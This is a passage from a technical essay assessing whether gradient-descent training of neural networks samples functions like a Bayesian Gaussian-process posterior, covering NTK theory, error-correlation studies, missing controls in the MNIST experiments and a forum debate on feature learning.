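where $c_f$ is above 1 if the basin is larger than the region's volume alone would suggest, and below 1 if it is smaller. Suppose that $c_f$ is unrelated to the posterior probability and typically varies by a factor of 3 from one function to another. If the posterior probabilities typically vary by a factor of 1,000, the logarithms of the two probabilities have a correlation of 0.99. If they vary by a factor of 10, the correlation is 0.90, and for a factor of 2 it is only 0.53. The argument therefore works only where the posterior strongly prefers some functions to others, which is why Mingard and colleagues expected it to fail with randomised labels.

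It also fails if small regions tend to have unusually large basins, which can happen because a basin's size depends on its region's shape as well as its volume. In a plane, a square with sides of length 1 has the same area as a strip 100 long and 0.01 wide. If training moved every starting point straight to the nearest solution, starting points from a band 100 wide would end up in the strip. The MNIST network has nearly two million weights, so its regions can have much stranger shapes than a strip.

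Mingard and colleagues estimate basin size only from their counts of trained networks, so the argument makes a correlation plausible but does not predict how close it should be.

They also draw an analogy with evolution. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence, and many sequences fold into the same shape. In 2014, Schaper and Louis (Louis also co-wrote the MNIST study) described an effect they call the "arrival of the frequent", in which an evolving population reaches a shape with a probability roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that produce it. RNA found in nature shows the same pattern. If weights correspond to sequences and functions to shapes, SGD should reach functions roughly in proportion to their share of weight space.

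This analogy suits the experiments because it concerns which shapes evolution reaches first, and most of the training runs stopped the first time they fitted S. Its weak point is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent follows the steepest slope down and so could keep missing a common function that lies off its path. Mingard and colleagues find the analogy intriguing but say it needs more work.

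An argument from physics relies on noise instead. Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps, that each step adds a little white noise (random jolts of equal strength in every direction), and that the loss includes a penalty on large weights, which acts as the Gaussian prior. The weights eventually settle into a distribution with the same form as a Bayesian posterior. This procedure is known as Langevin training, and Helias and colleagues use it to connect Bayesian theory with gradient descent. In ordinary SGD, the noise comes from the choice of batches. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* that batch noise depends on the network's remaining errors and acts only in some directions. Their own theory assumes equal noise in all directions, and it predicts that the preference for functions with many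 weight settings disappears when the noise does. But plain gradient descent has no batch noise and still generalises nearly as well as SGD. Mingard and colleagues also warn that the physics argument may hold only after a prohibitively long time, and the MNIST runs stopped early. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the match.

### An exact case: models that are linear in their weights

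For some models, gradient descent samples from the posterior exactly. The output of these models is a weighted sum of features,

$$f(x) = w_1\phi_1(x) + w_2\phi_2(x) + \dots$$

where the features $\phi_i$ can be any fixed functions of the input. In 2017 Alexander Matthews and colleagues described a procedure for such models that they called "sample-then-optimize". Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, summarise their result. If the model has more weights than training examples and the labels contain no noise, one can draw initial weights from the prior, run gradient descent to convergence on the squared error, and obtain a sample from the posterior.

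Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples, and $y$ the list of labels. The proof takes four steps:

1. Draw the initial weights $w_0$ from independent Gaussians with equal variance.
2. The gradient of the squared error is $\Phi^T(\Phi w - y)$ (up to a constant), a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of those vectors. Any part of $w_0$ at right angles to all of them keeps its random starting value.
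3. Training converges when $\Phi w = y$. This equation completely determines the part of the weights that lies along the feature vectors, wherever it started.
4. Now condition the prior on the same labels instead. The equation $\Phi w = y$ again determines the part along the feature vectors. Because the weights are independent and have equal variance, the part at right angles is independent of this one, so the labels carry no information about it and it keeps its prior distribution.

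Both routes give one part of the weights the same fixed value and leave the other part with the same random distribution. In terms of outputs, the trained model is

$$f_\infty(E) = f_0(E) + K_{ES}K_{SS}^{-1}\big(y - f_0(S)\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the model before training and the kernel $K$ is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors. Training takes a random function from the prior and adds a correction that removes its errors on S. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis on large Bayesian models, this way of working with samples goes by the name of pathwise conditioning.

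Take a model with two weights, a training input with features (1, 0) and label +1, and a test input with features (0.9, 0.436). The kernel is then 1 between each input and itself and 0.9 between the two, as in the earlier one-point example. If the weights start at (−0.5, 0.8), training moves the first to 1 and leaves the second at 0.8, so the test output ends at $0.9 + 0.436 \times 0.8 = 1.25$. Over many random starts, the test output is $0.9 + 0.436\,w_2$, where $w_2$ is the starting value of the second weight. This output has mean 0.90 and variance 0.19, the same values that the posterior formula gives.

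In this setting, if SGD converges, it ends at the same weights as full gradient descent, whatever the batch size or learning rate, because a step on a small batch also moves the weights along the feature vectors of training examples. Adam can end at different weights because it rescales the step for each weight separately, which can move the weights in other directions. The batch-size experiments on MNIST used Adam, so their results don't contradict the theorem.

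The result also depends on the squared error. With cross-entropy loss, no finite outputs minimize the loss, so a linear classifier's weights keep growing after it has separated the classes. From any starting point, its boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between them. If training continued forever, every run would end at the same function, leaving no distribution to compare with a posterior.

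Osband and colleagues extended the result to noisy labels. Their method, as described in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020), adds fresh random noise to every label before training and penalises the weights for moving away from their starting values. Mingard and colleagues assume a noise variance of 0.002 in their MSE posterior but describe neither change in their training. Even a linear model trained in the ordinary way would therefore differ slightly from the posterior they calculated.

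Step 4 also needs the prior variances to match the learning rates. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate for every weight, so the prior has to give every weight the same variance. If some weights always start at zero, their prior has no spread, and Bayes' rule would leave them at zero whatever the labels were, but gradient descent would move them anyway. Something very similar happens in wide neural networks.

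### Infinitely wide networks

A neural network with several layers is not linear in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply the outputs of another. But Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, show that it behaves like a linear model if it is wide enough. As the layers widen, each weight has to move less to fit the data, and a first-order approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$ becomes accurate:

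$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here $\nabla f_0(x)$ contains the rate at which the output changes with each weight. These rates are the features of the linear model. The corresponding kernel, $\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x')$, is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. For squared error and a small enough learning rate, Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between the network and its linear approximation stays below a constant times one over the square root of the width throughout training.

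Two kernels now matter. The NNGP kernel $K$ describes how the outputs vary from one random initialisation to another. The NTK describes how far training on one input changes the output for another. After training to convergence, the outputs on E are Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$\mu = \Theta_{ES}\Theta_{SS}^{-1}y$$

$$\Sigma = K_{EE} + \Theta_{ES}\Theta_{SS}^{-1}K_{SS}\Theta_{SS}^{-1}\Theta_{SE} - \Theta_{ES}\Theta_{SS}^{-1}K_{SE} - K_{ES}\Theta_{SS}^{-1}\Theta_{SE}$$

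If we freeze every layer except the last at its random initial values, the network is exactly linear in the remaining weights. Only the last layer then contributes to the tangent kernel, and its contribution equals $K$. Replacing $\Theta$ with $K$ in the formulas gives $\mu = K_{ES}K_{SS}^{-1}y$ and $\Sigma = K_{EE} - K_{ES}K_{SS}^{-1}K_{SE}$, which is the NNGP posterior for labels without noise. So gradient descent samples from the posterior when it trains only the last layer, but Mingard and colleagues trained every layer of their networks.

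When all the layers train, Lee and colleagues write, the formulas do not describe posterior sampling from any probabilistic model, except possibly when the two kernels are proportional. The kernels are proportional, for instance, in a network without biases whose units pass on their inputs unchanged.

The example with one training point shows how the trained network's output distribution can differ from the posterior. The NNGP kernel stays at 1 and 0.9, but the NTK is now 2 between each point and itself and 1.7 between the two points. The trained network's test output has mean $1.7/2 = 0.85$ and variance $1 + 0.85^2 - 2 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.1925$, while the posterior has mean 0.90 and variance 0.19.

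One can reproduce these numbers with a linear model that has four weights. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ stand for the last layer, with the same features as before and random starting values. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ stand for the earlier layers, with features (1, 0) for the training input and (0.8, 0.6) for the test input. The earlier layers' features add 1 and 0.8 to the kernel, which makes 2 and 1.7. In the linear approximation, only changes in the earlier layers count, so $v_1$ and $v_2$ always start at zero. The training output starts at $w_1$ and has to reach 1. Since $w_1$ and $v_1$ have the same feature value, each covers half of the gap. The test output ends at

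$$0.9\,\frac{1+w_1}{2} + 0.436\,w_2 + 0.8\,\frac{1-w_1}{2} = 0.85 + 0.05\,w_1 + 0.436\,w_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the starting values. In the posterior, the test output is $0.9 + 0.436\,w_2$. The trained network's mean is different because some of the learning goes through the earlier layers, and its output keeps a trace of $w_1$, which conditioning on the label would have removed.

The same thing happens with any number of training examples. Rearranging the formula for the covariance gives

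$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{posterior}} + D K_{SS} D^T, \qquad D = \Theta_{ES}\Theta_{SS}^{-1} - K_{ES}K_{SS}^{-1}$$

The added term is never negative for any single test input, so a fully trained wide network's output varies at least as much as the noise-free NNGP posterior's. How much more it varies depends on $D$, the difference between how the two kernels predict test outputs from training outputs.

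He and colleagues proposed a correction for deep ensembles, which are collections of separately trained networks whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. They add a random function to each network's output and never train it. This function supplies the randomness that the earlier layers lack at the start, as random starting values for $v_1$ and $v_2$ would in the example. In the limit of infinite width, each network becomes an exact sample from a posterior, but one with the NTK as its prior kernel.

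| Test output in the example | Mean | Variance | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, or training only the last layer | 0.90 | 0.19 | 1.9% |
| Training all layers | 0.85 | 0.1925 | 2.6% |
| Training all layers, with the added random function | 0.85 | 0.555 | 12.7% |

Ordinary training comes much closer to the NNGP posterior than corrected training does, although only corrected training samples from a posterior. He et al. prove that their ensembles in general make more conservative predictions than ordinary ones. Mingard et al. write that the NTK can be used to prove that gradient descent samples from the Bayesian posterior. This claim is too strong for the networks they trained, because it holds only if the inner layers are frozen, the extra function is added, or the kernels are proportional.

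The size of the gap in real networks depends on the kernels. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples, and looked at their outputs for inputs blended from two training examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the NTK formulas closely throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different. They also found that the linear approximation gets worse as the training set grows and better as the network widens. The main MNIST experiment used a narrower network and nearly 80 times as many examples, so the approximation was probably less accurate there.

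The formulas for $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ also assume that training continues to convergence. If training in the one-point example stops as soon as the training output is positive, half of the networks never train because their output starts positive, and the rest stop when their output reaches zero. The test output then has the correct sign in about 66% of runs, compared with 86% under the 0-1 posterior and 97% after full training. Stopping early should have a much smaller effect on MNIST, because the experiments checked for a perfect fit only at the end of each epoch, and by the time the last of 10,000 images was classified correctly, the outputs for most of the others were probably well past zero. But it may help to explain why overtraining brought the optimisers closer to the posterior.

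### The tangent kernel's predictions on MNIST

Mingard and colleagues also tested the NTK directly. They drew ten million functions from its predicted distribution for the fully connected MNIST network and compared them with ten million draws from the NNGP posterior and a million SGD runs.

| | NTK | Gaussian process | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average error | 1.69% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
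| Probability on functions that the NTK also found | – | 77.5% | 65.8% |

The three methods have similar average errors, but their function counts clearly differ. Every function that the NTK found also appeared in the other two samples, but the NTK missed functions that together account for more than a fifth of the Gaussian process's probability and about a third of SGD's. Some of these functions are fairly probable under both. Too few draws can't explain these misses, since a function with a probability of one in 1,000 should appear about 10,000 times in ten million draws.

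The NNGP posterior predicted SGD's functions much better than the NTK did, even though the NTK describes gradient descent and the NNGP posterior leaves out training. This makes the match between SGD and the posterior harder to explain with wide-network theory. In the main experiment, a million samples from the NNGP posterior included functions that account for 97.7% of SGD's probability.

The disagreement may come from a few images. Errors on different images were roughly independent in the main experiment. If the Gaussian process misclassified one particular image in 22.5% of its samples and the NTK never did, the NTK would miss every function that gets this image wrong. That alone would produce the 77.5%. Mingard and colleagues report that the NTK very strongly favours one function with two errors, which leaves little probability for other functions.

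They suggest that the NTK's infinitely small learning rate may be responsible. That could explain why SGD finds functions that the NTK misses, but the Gaussian process finds many of them too, and it has no learning rate. Feature learning in the trained networks can't explain this difference between the Gaussian process and the NTK either, because neither infinite-width calculation includes it.

The covariance formula makes the result more puzzling, because for noise-free labels the NTK's outputs should vary at least as much as the posterior's. More variation would normally spread the draws over more functions, unless the NTK's mean outputs also lie further from zero. The noise variance of 0.002 in the Gaussian-process calculation might account for some of the difference, because it widens the posterior and the NTK formulas for full training have no such term. Repeating the comparison with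 the same noise assumption for both would show how much of the difference remains.

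## How much does a correlation between function frequencies prove?

SGD and the Gaussian process have 913 functions in common in the main MNIST experiment. Error rates on single images largely determine how often each function appears, so these functions are not independent confirmations. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of those error rates matter and on why they are similar for the two methods.

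### A few error rates behind hundreds of functions

Multiplying single-image rates predicts a function's frequency only if a network's mistakes on different images are nearly independent. Mingard and colleagues found that this product rule held closely for both SGD and the Gaussian process.

Neither method guarantees this independence. The Gaussian process gives all the test outputs a joint distribution, and correlated outputs would produce correlated errors. If networks misclassified each of two images half the time, and the outputs for the two images had a correlation of 0.3, they would misclassify both in 30% of draws instead of the 25% expected under independence.

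Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that errors on different test images were nearly independent across training runs, on a harder task and a much larger test set. He trained a convolutional network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and recorded its answers on all 10,000 test images. One image was classified correctly in 21,736 runs and another in 36,392. If the errors were independent, about 13,184 networks should have classified both correctly, and 13,103 did. Only five pairs in the whole test set departed from independence by more than 2%.

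However, independence held only after long training. After 64 epochs, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors would give. After four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points instead of the predicted 0.22, which suggests that some of the briefly trained networks were more accurate overall than others. The product rule worked well for the MNIST functions that Mingard and colleagues could check, even though those networks mostly stopped training as soon as they fitted S, which might have made their errors dependent too.

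In a made-up example, three classifiers make independent errors on three test images. Classifier A misreads the images at rates of 60%, 5% and 1%. Classifier B's rates are nearly the same, at 55%, 6% and 1.2%, while classifier C's are clearly different, at 20%, 10% and 3%. Three images allow eight functions, and the probability of each is the product of the error rates for the images it misreads and the success rates for the others.

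| Images misread | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 41.8% | 69.8% |
| 1 | 56.4% | 51.1% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 1.98% | 2.67% | 7.76% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.51% | 2.16% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.97% | 3.26% | 1.94% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.57% | 0.62% | 0.54% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.020% | 0.032% | 0.24% |
| All three | 0.030% | 0.040% | 0.060% |

All eight probabilities for A and B match to within a factor of 1.7, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.999. But this required only three rates to match, one per image. With ten images, ten matching rates would make the probabilities of 1,024 functions correlate.

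C makes half as many errors as A and usually gets the first image right, which A usually gets wrong. Even so, the logarithms of their probabilities have a correlation of 0.92, and their probabilities for seven of the eight functions agree to within a factor of six. On a logarithmic plot, A and C would look like a fairly good match.

Jordan derives a formula that helps estimate how many images' error rates matter in the real experiment. For two-class tasks, it predicts how much a network's test error varies between runs, assuming that the share of networks choosing a label matches how often that label is correct. The predictions were close on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. If errors on different images are independent, the formula and SGD's average of 1.88 errors imply that the MNIST test set behaves roughly as if networks misread four images half the time and never misread the other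 96. This is an inference from a formula that holds on average over test sets, and the actual set has one image that almost every network gets wrong. But it suggests that the 913 functions mostly reflect agreement on a handful of images.

### Would any good classifier have matched?

The chance of picking the same four images out of 100 by luck is about one in four million, so the agreement on hard images can't be a coincidence. The agreement may arise because SGD finds functions in proportion to the posterior, or because some digits are so badly written that any competent classifier misreads them.

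Research on shared errors gives reason to take the second explanation seriously. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A typical pair of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8% of the photographs and wrong on the same 4.7%.

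They also looked at 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automated architecture search. These averaged 96.8% accuracy, so their error rate is closer to those in the function-counting experiments. A typical pair agreed on 97.5% of the photographs, so when one network misclassifies a photograph, another does too about 61% of the time, compared with about 3% if their errors were unrelated.

This doesn't contradict Jordan's result. Different networks tend to fail on the same images, but whether a given network fails on one hard image has little to do with whether it fails on another.

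*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measured shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Kappa is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Among 16 standard convolutional networks classifying line drawings, the highest kappa was 0.793, between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different family. The averages that Mania and colleagues report correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 on both of their datasets.

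Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, changed one feature of an ImageNet network at a time, including its architecture, its optimiser and the order of its training data. Agreement, measured by kappa, stayed around 0.7 in every case. Changing the architecture lowered it no more than allowing the graphics processor's small random variations did.

This supports the view that the optimiser has little influence on which images a network gets wrong. But it also implies that the architecture has little influence, and the posterior is supposed to capture the bias of a particular architecture. If a different architecture's posterior would have matched SGD's counts just as well, the match is only weak evidence about how this network's weights map to functions.

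Shared errors also occur outside image classification, a question Mania and colleagues had left open. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models share more of their errors.

The evidence doesn't extend to every competent classifier, though. Almost all of these systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, often on the same data, so their shared errors could come from the way they learn as well as from the images. People are competent classifiers too, and they make different mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kappa was 0.711 between two quite different networks and 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between a standard network and a person. But when Meding and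 colleagues showed people pairs of ImageNet photographs, one that networks always get right and one that they always get wrong, people picked the easier one 81% of the time. So some of the difficulty seems to be in the images.

Meding and colleagues also removed the easiest and hardest photographs. In a group of 11 very different models, 46.0% of the photographs were "trivial", meaning that all the models, or all but one, got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that all, or all but one, got them wrong. On the remaining photographs, kappa fell sharply and in many cases came close to zero. Some of that fall is expected, because the procedure removes the photographs on which the models agree most. Still, it shows that many easy images can hide real differences between models.

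The same step would help with the MNIST comparison. Most of the 100 digits are trivial for both SGD and the Gaussian process, and one is nearly impossible, so the two methods can disagree mainly on the images in between. A single image can matter a lot. The Gaussian process misclassified two CIFAR-10 photographs about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them only about 5% of the time. If two functions differ only on such a photograph, the product rule implies that the frequency of the function that gets it wrong, relative to the one that gets it right, is about 57 times as high under the Gaussian process as under SGD.

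### The control that is missing

Comparing the trained networks with a different architecture's posterior would separate the two explanations. If a fully connected network's function counts match a convolutional network's Gaussian process as well as they match the fully connected one, shared difficulty explains the correlation. If they match the fully connected process much better, the posterior captures something specific to the architecture.

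Mingard and colleagues do not report this comparison. The closest they come is pairing a convolutional network that used batch normalisation with the kernel of the same network without it. They found that batch normalisation made relatively little difference. This mismatch is too mild for us to learn much from it, but the result shows that the SGD and Gaussian-process frequencies can still match when the kernel isn't quite right.

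They could run a proper control without training many more networks. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a convolutional network with pooling on Fashion-MNIST, all with Adam and cross-entropy loss. If the three experiments used the same training and test images, the only extra work would be to calculate each architecture's posterior for the functions that the other two found. A random forest, which combines many randomised decision trees and doesn't use gradient descent, would be another useful control. Its error rates on the 100 digits would show how much of the agreement can be had from a learner that isn't a neural network.

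Their results are some evidence against the strongest version of the shared-difficulty explanation. If similar accuracy were enough for agreement, the NTK should have matched SGD on MNIST about as well as the Gaussian process did, but it missed functions that account for a third of SGD's probability. The agreement also broke down when some of the training labels were wrong. Two good classifiers can therefore disagree on function frequencies, although a different error rate on a single image might explain the NTK's result.

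Other results suggest the test is easy to pass. The same posterior correlated well with the counts for RMSprop and Adagrad, even though Adagrad made 2.6 times as many errors. Adding pooling to the convolutional network moved the posterior and the trained networks in the same direction. This favours an architecture-specific explanation, but it was only one change, and the evidence came mainly from one prominent function.

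Even if shared difficulty explained the whole correlation, there would still be support for one of the main conclusions, that good generalisation doesn't require a special property of SGD. The Gaussian process predicts MNIST digits about as well as SGD does, without any gradient descent. This is enough to argue for that conclusion, as far as the Gaussian process represents a randomly sampled network. The more specific claim that SGD finds each function at close to its posterior rate would be weaker.

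### Which functions the plots can show

A function appears in its proper place on a plot only if it passes the cut-off in both samples, so some disagreements are missing from the cloud of dots. Suppose SGD finds two functions four times as often as the posterior predicts. With a million samples of each kind, a function with expected counts of 2,000 and 500 would appear clearly off the diagonal, while one with expected counts of 20 and 5 would usually end up on an axis. The cloud therefore looks tighter at its lower end than it would with more samples.

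The charge of selection has a good answer for MSE loss, but that answer does not apply to the CE plots. For MSE, Mingard and colleagues sampled the two distributions independently, so SGD did not affect which functions appeared in the posterior sample. Functions that only one method found account for just 2.3% of SGD's probability and 0.04% of the Gaussian process's.

Mingard and colleagues also stress that the agreement would be very unlikely by chance. The average posterior probability of a labelling that fits S is about $10^{-30}$, yet the same few tens of labellings dominate both distributions.

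However, most of that contrast comes from accuracy. A function that appears once in a million runs is already $10^{24}$ times as probable as the average, and any classifier with an error rate of 2% will produce functions like this. The $10^{30}$ figure mainly reflects how much better than guessing the two methods are. Whether they agree with each other depends on the much smaller set of accurate functions.

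The product rule could extend the comparison to rarer functions. If SGD misclassifies each of two images once in 10,000 runs, it should misclassify both about once in 100 million, so a sample of a million runs would almost never include that function. Comparing single-image error rates between SGD and the Gaussian process would therefore test functions that are far too rare to count, as long as errors are still independent for those functions. This wouldn't work for functions with dozens of errors, because SGD misclassifies the easiest images too rarely to measure.

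### Putting a number on the agreement

Mingard and colleagues describe the correlation as remarkably close, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. They give the average errors, say that probabilities typically agree to within a factor of ten, and report how much probability lies on functions that both methods found.

A correlation coefficient would not have added much. Geirhos and colleagues leave correlation out of their analysis because earlier work had shown that it isn't a suitable measure of agreement. If every posterior probability for the functions on a plot were ten times too low, the correlation of the logarithms would still be perfect.

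The shared probability has a different weakness, because it counts a function as shared if both methods found it even once, however different the two frequencies are. In the example with three images, a large enough sample from any classifier would contain all eight functions, so A and C would share 100% of their probability.

A better measure is the overlap, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each function and adds these up. It equals 1 only if the distributions are identical.

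| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of logarithms | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Probability on shared functions | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap | 95% | 60% |

The overlap gives most weight to the functions that networks produce most often, while the correlation of logarithms gives the same weight to a function seen ten times as to one seen 100,000 times. Where both samples are large, as in the main MNIST experiment, one could calculate the overlap from the existing counts. For the smaller experiments, one would first need to estimate how much sampling noise alone would lower it.

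Logarithmic axes are still reasonable for testing whether the posterior picks out the right functions from an enormous set. But they are poor for testing whether SGD and random sampling behave alike in practice, because A and C are within a factor of six of each other on nearly every function, yet one makes twice as many errors as the other.

### One split, two classes and a choice of prior

Most of the results come from one fixed training set and one fixed test set per dataset. If only a handful of images in each test set matter, this is a bigger limitation than the number of training runs suggests, because training a million more networks would only give more precise estimates of the same few error rates. Mingard and colleagues tried a second MNIST test set and found a similar correlation but a slightly different slope. They suspect the difference in slope is partly due to EP.

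Testing on more images would improve the evidence and take very little compute once the networks are trained. The 59,900 digits outside S and E would make 599 more test sets of 100. Comparing SGD's error rates with the Gaussian process's on all of them would provide hundreds or thousands of informative images instead of a few. Varying the training set would take much more compute, because the networks would have to be trained again.

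Using two classes also makes agreement easier. If two networks both misclassify a digit in the odd-or-even task, they must give it the same wrong label. With ten classes, one might label it a 3 and the other an 8, so misclassifying the same hard images would no longer guarantee that their functions match. A practical reason for using two classes is that ten would split the runs over many more functions, so fewer would recur. But comparing how often each wrong label occurs on individual images would avoid this problem, since it doesn't require whole functions to repeat.

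Finally, calculating the posterior requires choosing the variance of the prior. For their seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that different choices hardly changed the overall curve of function probabilities, ranked from most to least common. But the match with training was weaker at the smaller of the two variances they compared. Mingard and colleagues removed most of this freedom by tying the prior to SGD's initialisation, but they still had to choose the spread of the biases and the noise variance, and they don't report how sensitive the match is to either.

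A sharper test would compare joint errors. For each pair of images, it would subtract the product of the two individual error rates from the share of networks that misclassify both, then check whether the differences for SGD match those for the posterior. The test would work best on images unlike the training data, such as sketches shown to networks trained on photographs, because Jordan found far more dependence between errors on such images. Repeating the test with a different architecture's posterior would show whether any match is specific to the network's own architecture.

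## Can an infinitely wide network stand in for one that learns features?

As a practical network trains, its inner layers learn patterns that help with the task. Image classifiers, for example, learn to detect edges, textures, parts of objects and finally whole objects. The NNGP can't do this, because conditioning an infinitely wide network on data doesn't change its inner layers. Neal, who first described the limit, found it disappointing for this reason. If feature learning matters for generalisation, the Gaussian process may be a poor guide to what real networks do, however well it matches them on MNIST.

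### Why the inner layers stay the same

Suppose that a network's output for one training image is the sum of $N$ independent Gaussian contributions, one from each hidden unit, each with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The output then has variance 1. Conditioning on the output being 1 moves the mean of each contribution from 0 to $1/N$. Each contribution still has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so its mean shifts by only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ standard deviations, which is about 3% of a standard deviation for 1,024 units and 0.1% for a million. Each unit hardly changes, but the shifts add up to the full change in the output's mean from 0 to 1. Most of each shift comes from the last-layer weight that multiplies the unit's output, and the weights in earlier layers move less.

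In the infinite-width limit, conditioning on the training data leaves the distribution of every layer but the last unchanged. Mingard, Rees and colleagues define feature learning as a change during training in the correlation between a layer's outputs for two different inputs. These correlations stay fixed in an infinitely wide network under the standard scaling.

### The 2021 exchange

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post by "interstice" on an AI alignment research forum, raised this as an objection to the MNIST study. The argument continued in the comments on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, another forum member's summary of the research, where Mingard replied at length.

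The critic's main example was a "car detector", a single unit that responds to cars. An SGD-trained network can develop such a unit, and a few of them may be enough to fit the data. A Gaussian process has to approximate the same behaviour with a huge weighted sum of random features. The sum can agree with the car detector on every training image and still be wrong on new ones. The critic thought the sum would probably generalise worse, but acknowledged that this was intuition rather than evidence.

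One commenter doubted that a car detector would have to be learned, because large random networks contain subnetworks that perform as well as a trained network. But the right subnetwork still has to be found, and cutting connections in the inner layers changes what the remaining units compute. This is also a kind of feature learning, and the Gaussian process has no equivalent.

The critic's other argument concerned transfer learning, where a network trained on one task learns a second task from less data. A Gaussian process can carry over only its predictions, which hurt performance if eyes count towards the label in the first task and against it in the second. A network that has learned to detect eyes can keep the detector and change the weight attached to it. A co-author of *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, apparently Valle Pérez, replied that transfer is possible without feature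 learning, because the posterior from a large dataset can serve as the prior for a new one. That is true, but this method still carries over only predictions, as the critic described.

Mingard answered that the Gaussian process doesn't have to resemble the inside of a trained network. He claims that SGD finds functions in proportion to the volume of weight space they occupy around the initialisation, and uses the Gaussian process only to estimate that volume. The distinction is fair, because a calculation can give the right volume without learning any features. But the Gaussian process gives the volume for an infinitely wide network. If some inner layers in a finite network suit the task much better than others, the finite network's volumes may be different, so the reply assumes part of what is in dispute.

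### Would freezing the inner layers change anything?

Mingard also argued that feature learning can't improve the inductive bias of a randomly sampled network. Suppose we draw the inner layers at random, freeze them, and then sample only the last layer until the network fits S. According to Mingard, this gives exactly the same posterior, on average, as sampling the whole network, at any width. If the frozen layers make a perfect fit impossible, the 0-1 likelihood rules out that draw.

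To check this, let $u$ stand for the inner weights and $p(u)$ for their prior. Let $P(S|u)$ be the chance that a random last layer on top of $u$ fits S, and $P(f|u)$ the chance that it gives a particular function $f$ that fits S. Sampling the whole network gives

$$P_B(f|S) = \frac{\int p(u)\,P(f|u)\,du}{\int p(u)\,P(S|u)\,du}$$

If we freeze $u$ and keep redrawing the last layer until it fits, we get

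$$P_{\text{frozen}}(f|S) = \int p(u)\,\frac{P(f|u)}{P(S|u)}\,du$$

If some inner layers can't fit S at all, we leave them out and rescale $p(u)$. The two results agree if $P(S|u)$ is the same for every $u$. This holds at infinite width, where all random inner layers give the same kernel, but generally not at finite width. Whole-network sampling gives more weight to inner layers that fit S more easily, while freezing gives equal weight to all that can fit it. We could restore the agreement by redrawing the inner layers after every failed attempt, but then they would no longer be frozen.

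The difference can be large. In this made-up example, a few random inner layers happen to suit the task.

| Inner layers | Share of prior | Chance that a random last layer fits S | Chance that a fitting network generalises well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 20% |

With whole-network sampling, 91% of the networks that fit S have suitable inner layers, and 84% of all fitting networks generalise well. With frozen inner layers, only 21% generalise well. Conditioning on the data makes suitable features far more common, which improves generalisation without gradient descent.

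So the frozen-layer argument is correct only for the infinite network. The example also counts against the critic's suspicion that finite width would add little to random sampling. But it doesn't show that SGD finds suitable features at the same rate as random sampling, and the critic was right that this needs separate evidence.

Mingard had also suggested that the inner layers of a very wide, randomly sampled network might change even if its predictions didn't. The critic later found a paper that derives the posterior for each layer's weights in the standard infinite-width limit. Only the last layer's posterior differs from its prior, which rules out Mingard's suggestion for that limit.

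Mingard argued that features make networks compact. An ImageNet photograph has about 200,000 input values, and the layers of ResNet-18, a common image network, are at least a hundred times narrower. With so few units, random inner layers can't support the right function, so training has to adjust them. A wide enough network would have all the random features it needed. The critic saw no reason why a very wide network with frozen layers, a narrow one with randomly sampled weights and a narrow one trained by SGD should all prefer the same functions. Mingard agreed that width affects inductive bias, called the overall view a conjecture, and wanted a rigorous comparison between SGD and random sampling at finite width before accepting it.

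### Where fixed kernels fall behind

If features only make networks compact, an infinitely wide network should be just as accurate without them. A participant in the discussion of *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue about two schools of statistics, raised a related objection. They pointed out that the Gaussian process in the MNIST study predicts worse than the trained network, and concluded that the network's resemblance to the Gaussian process can't explain why it works well.

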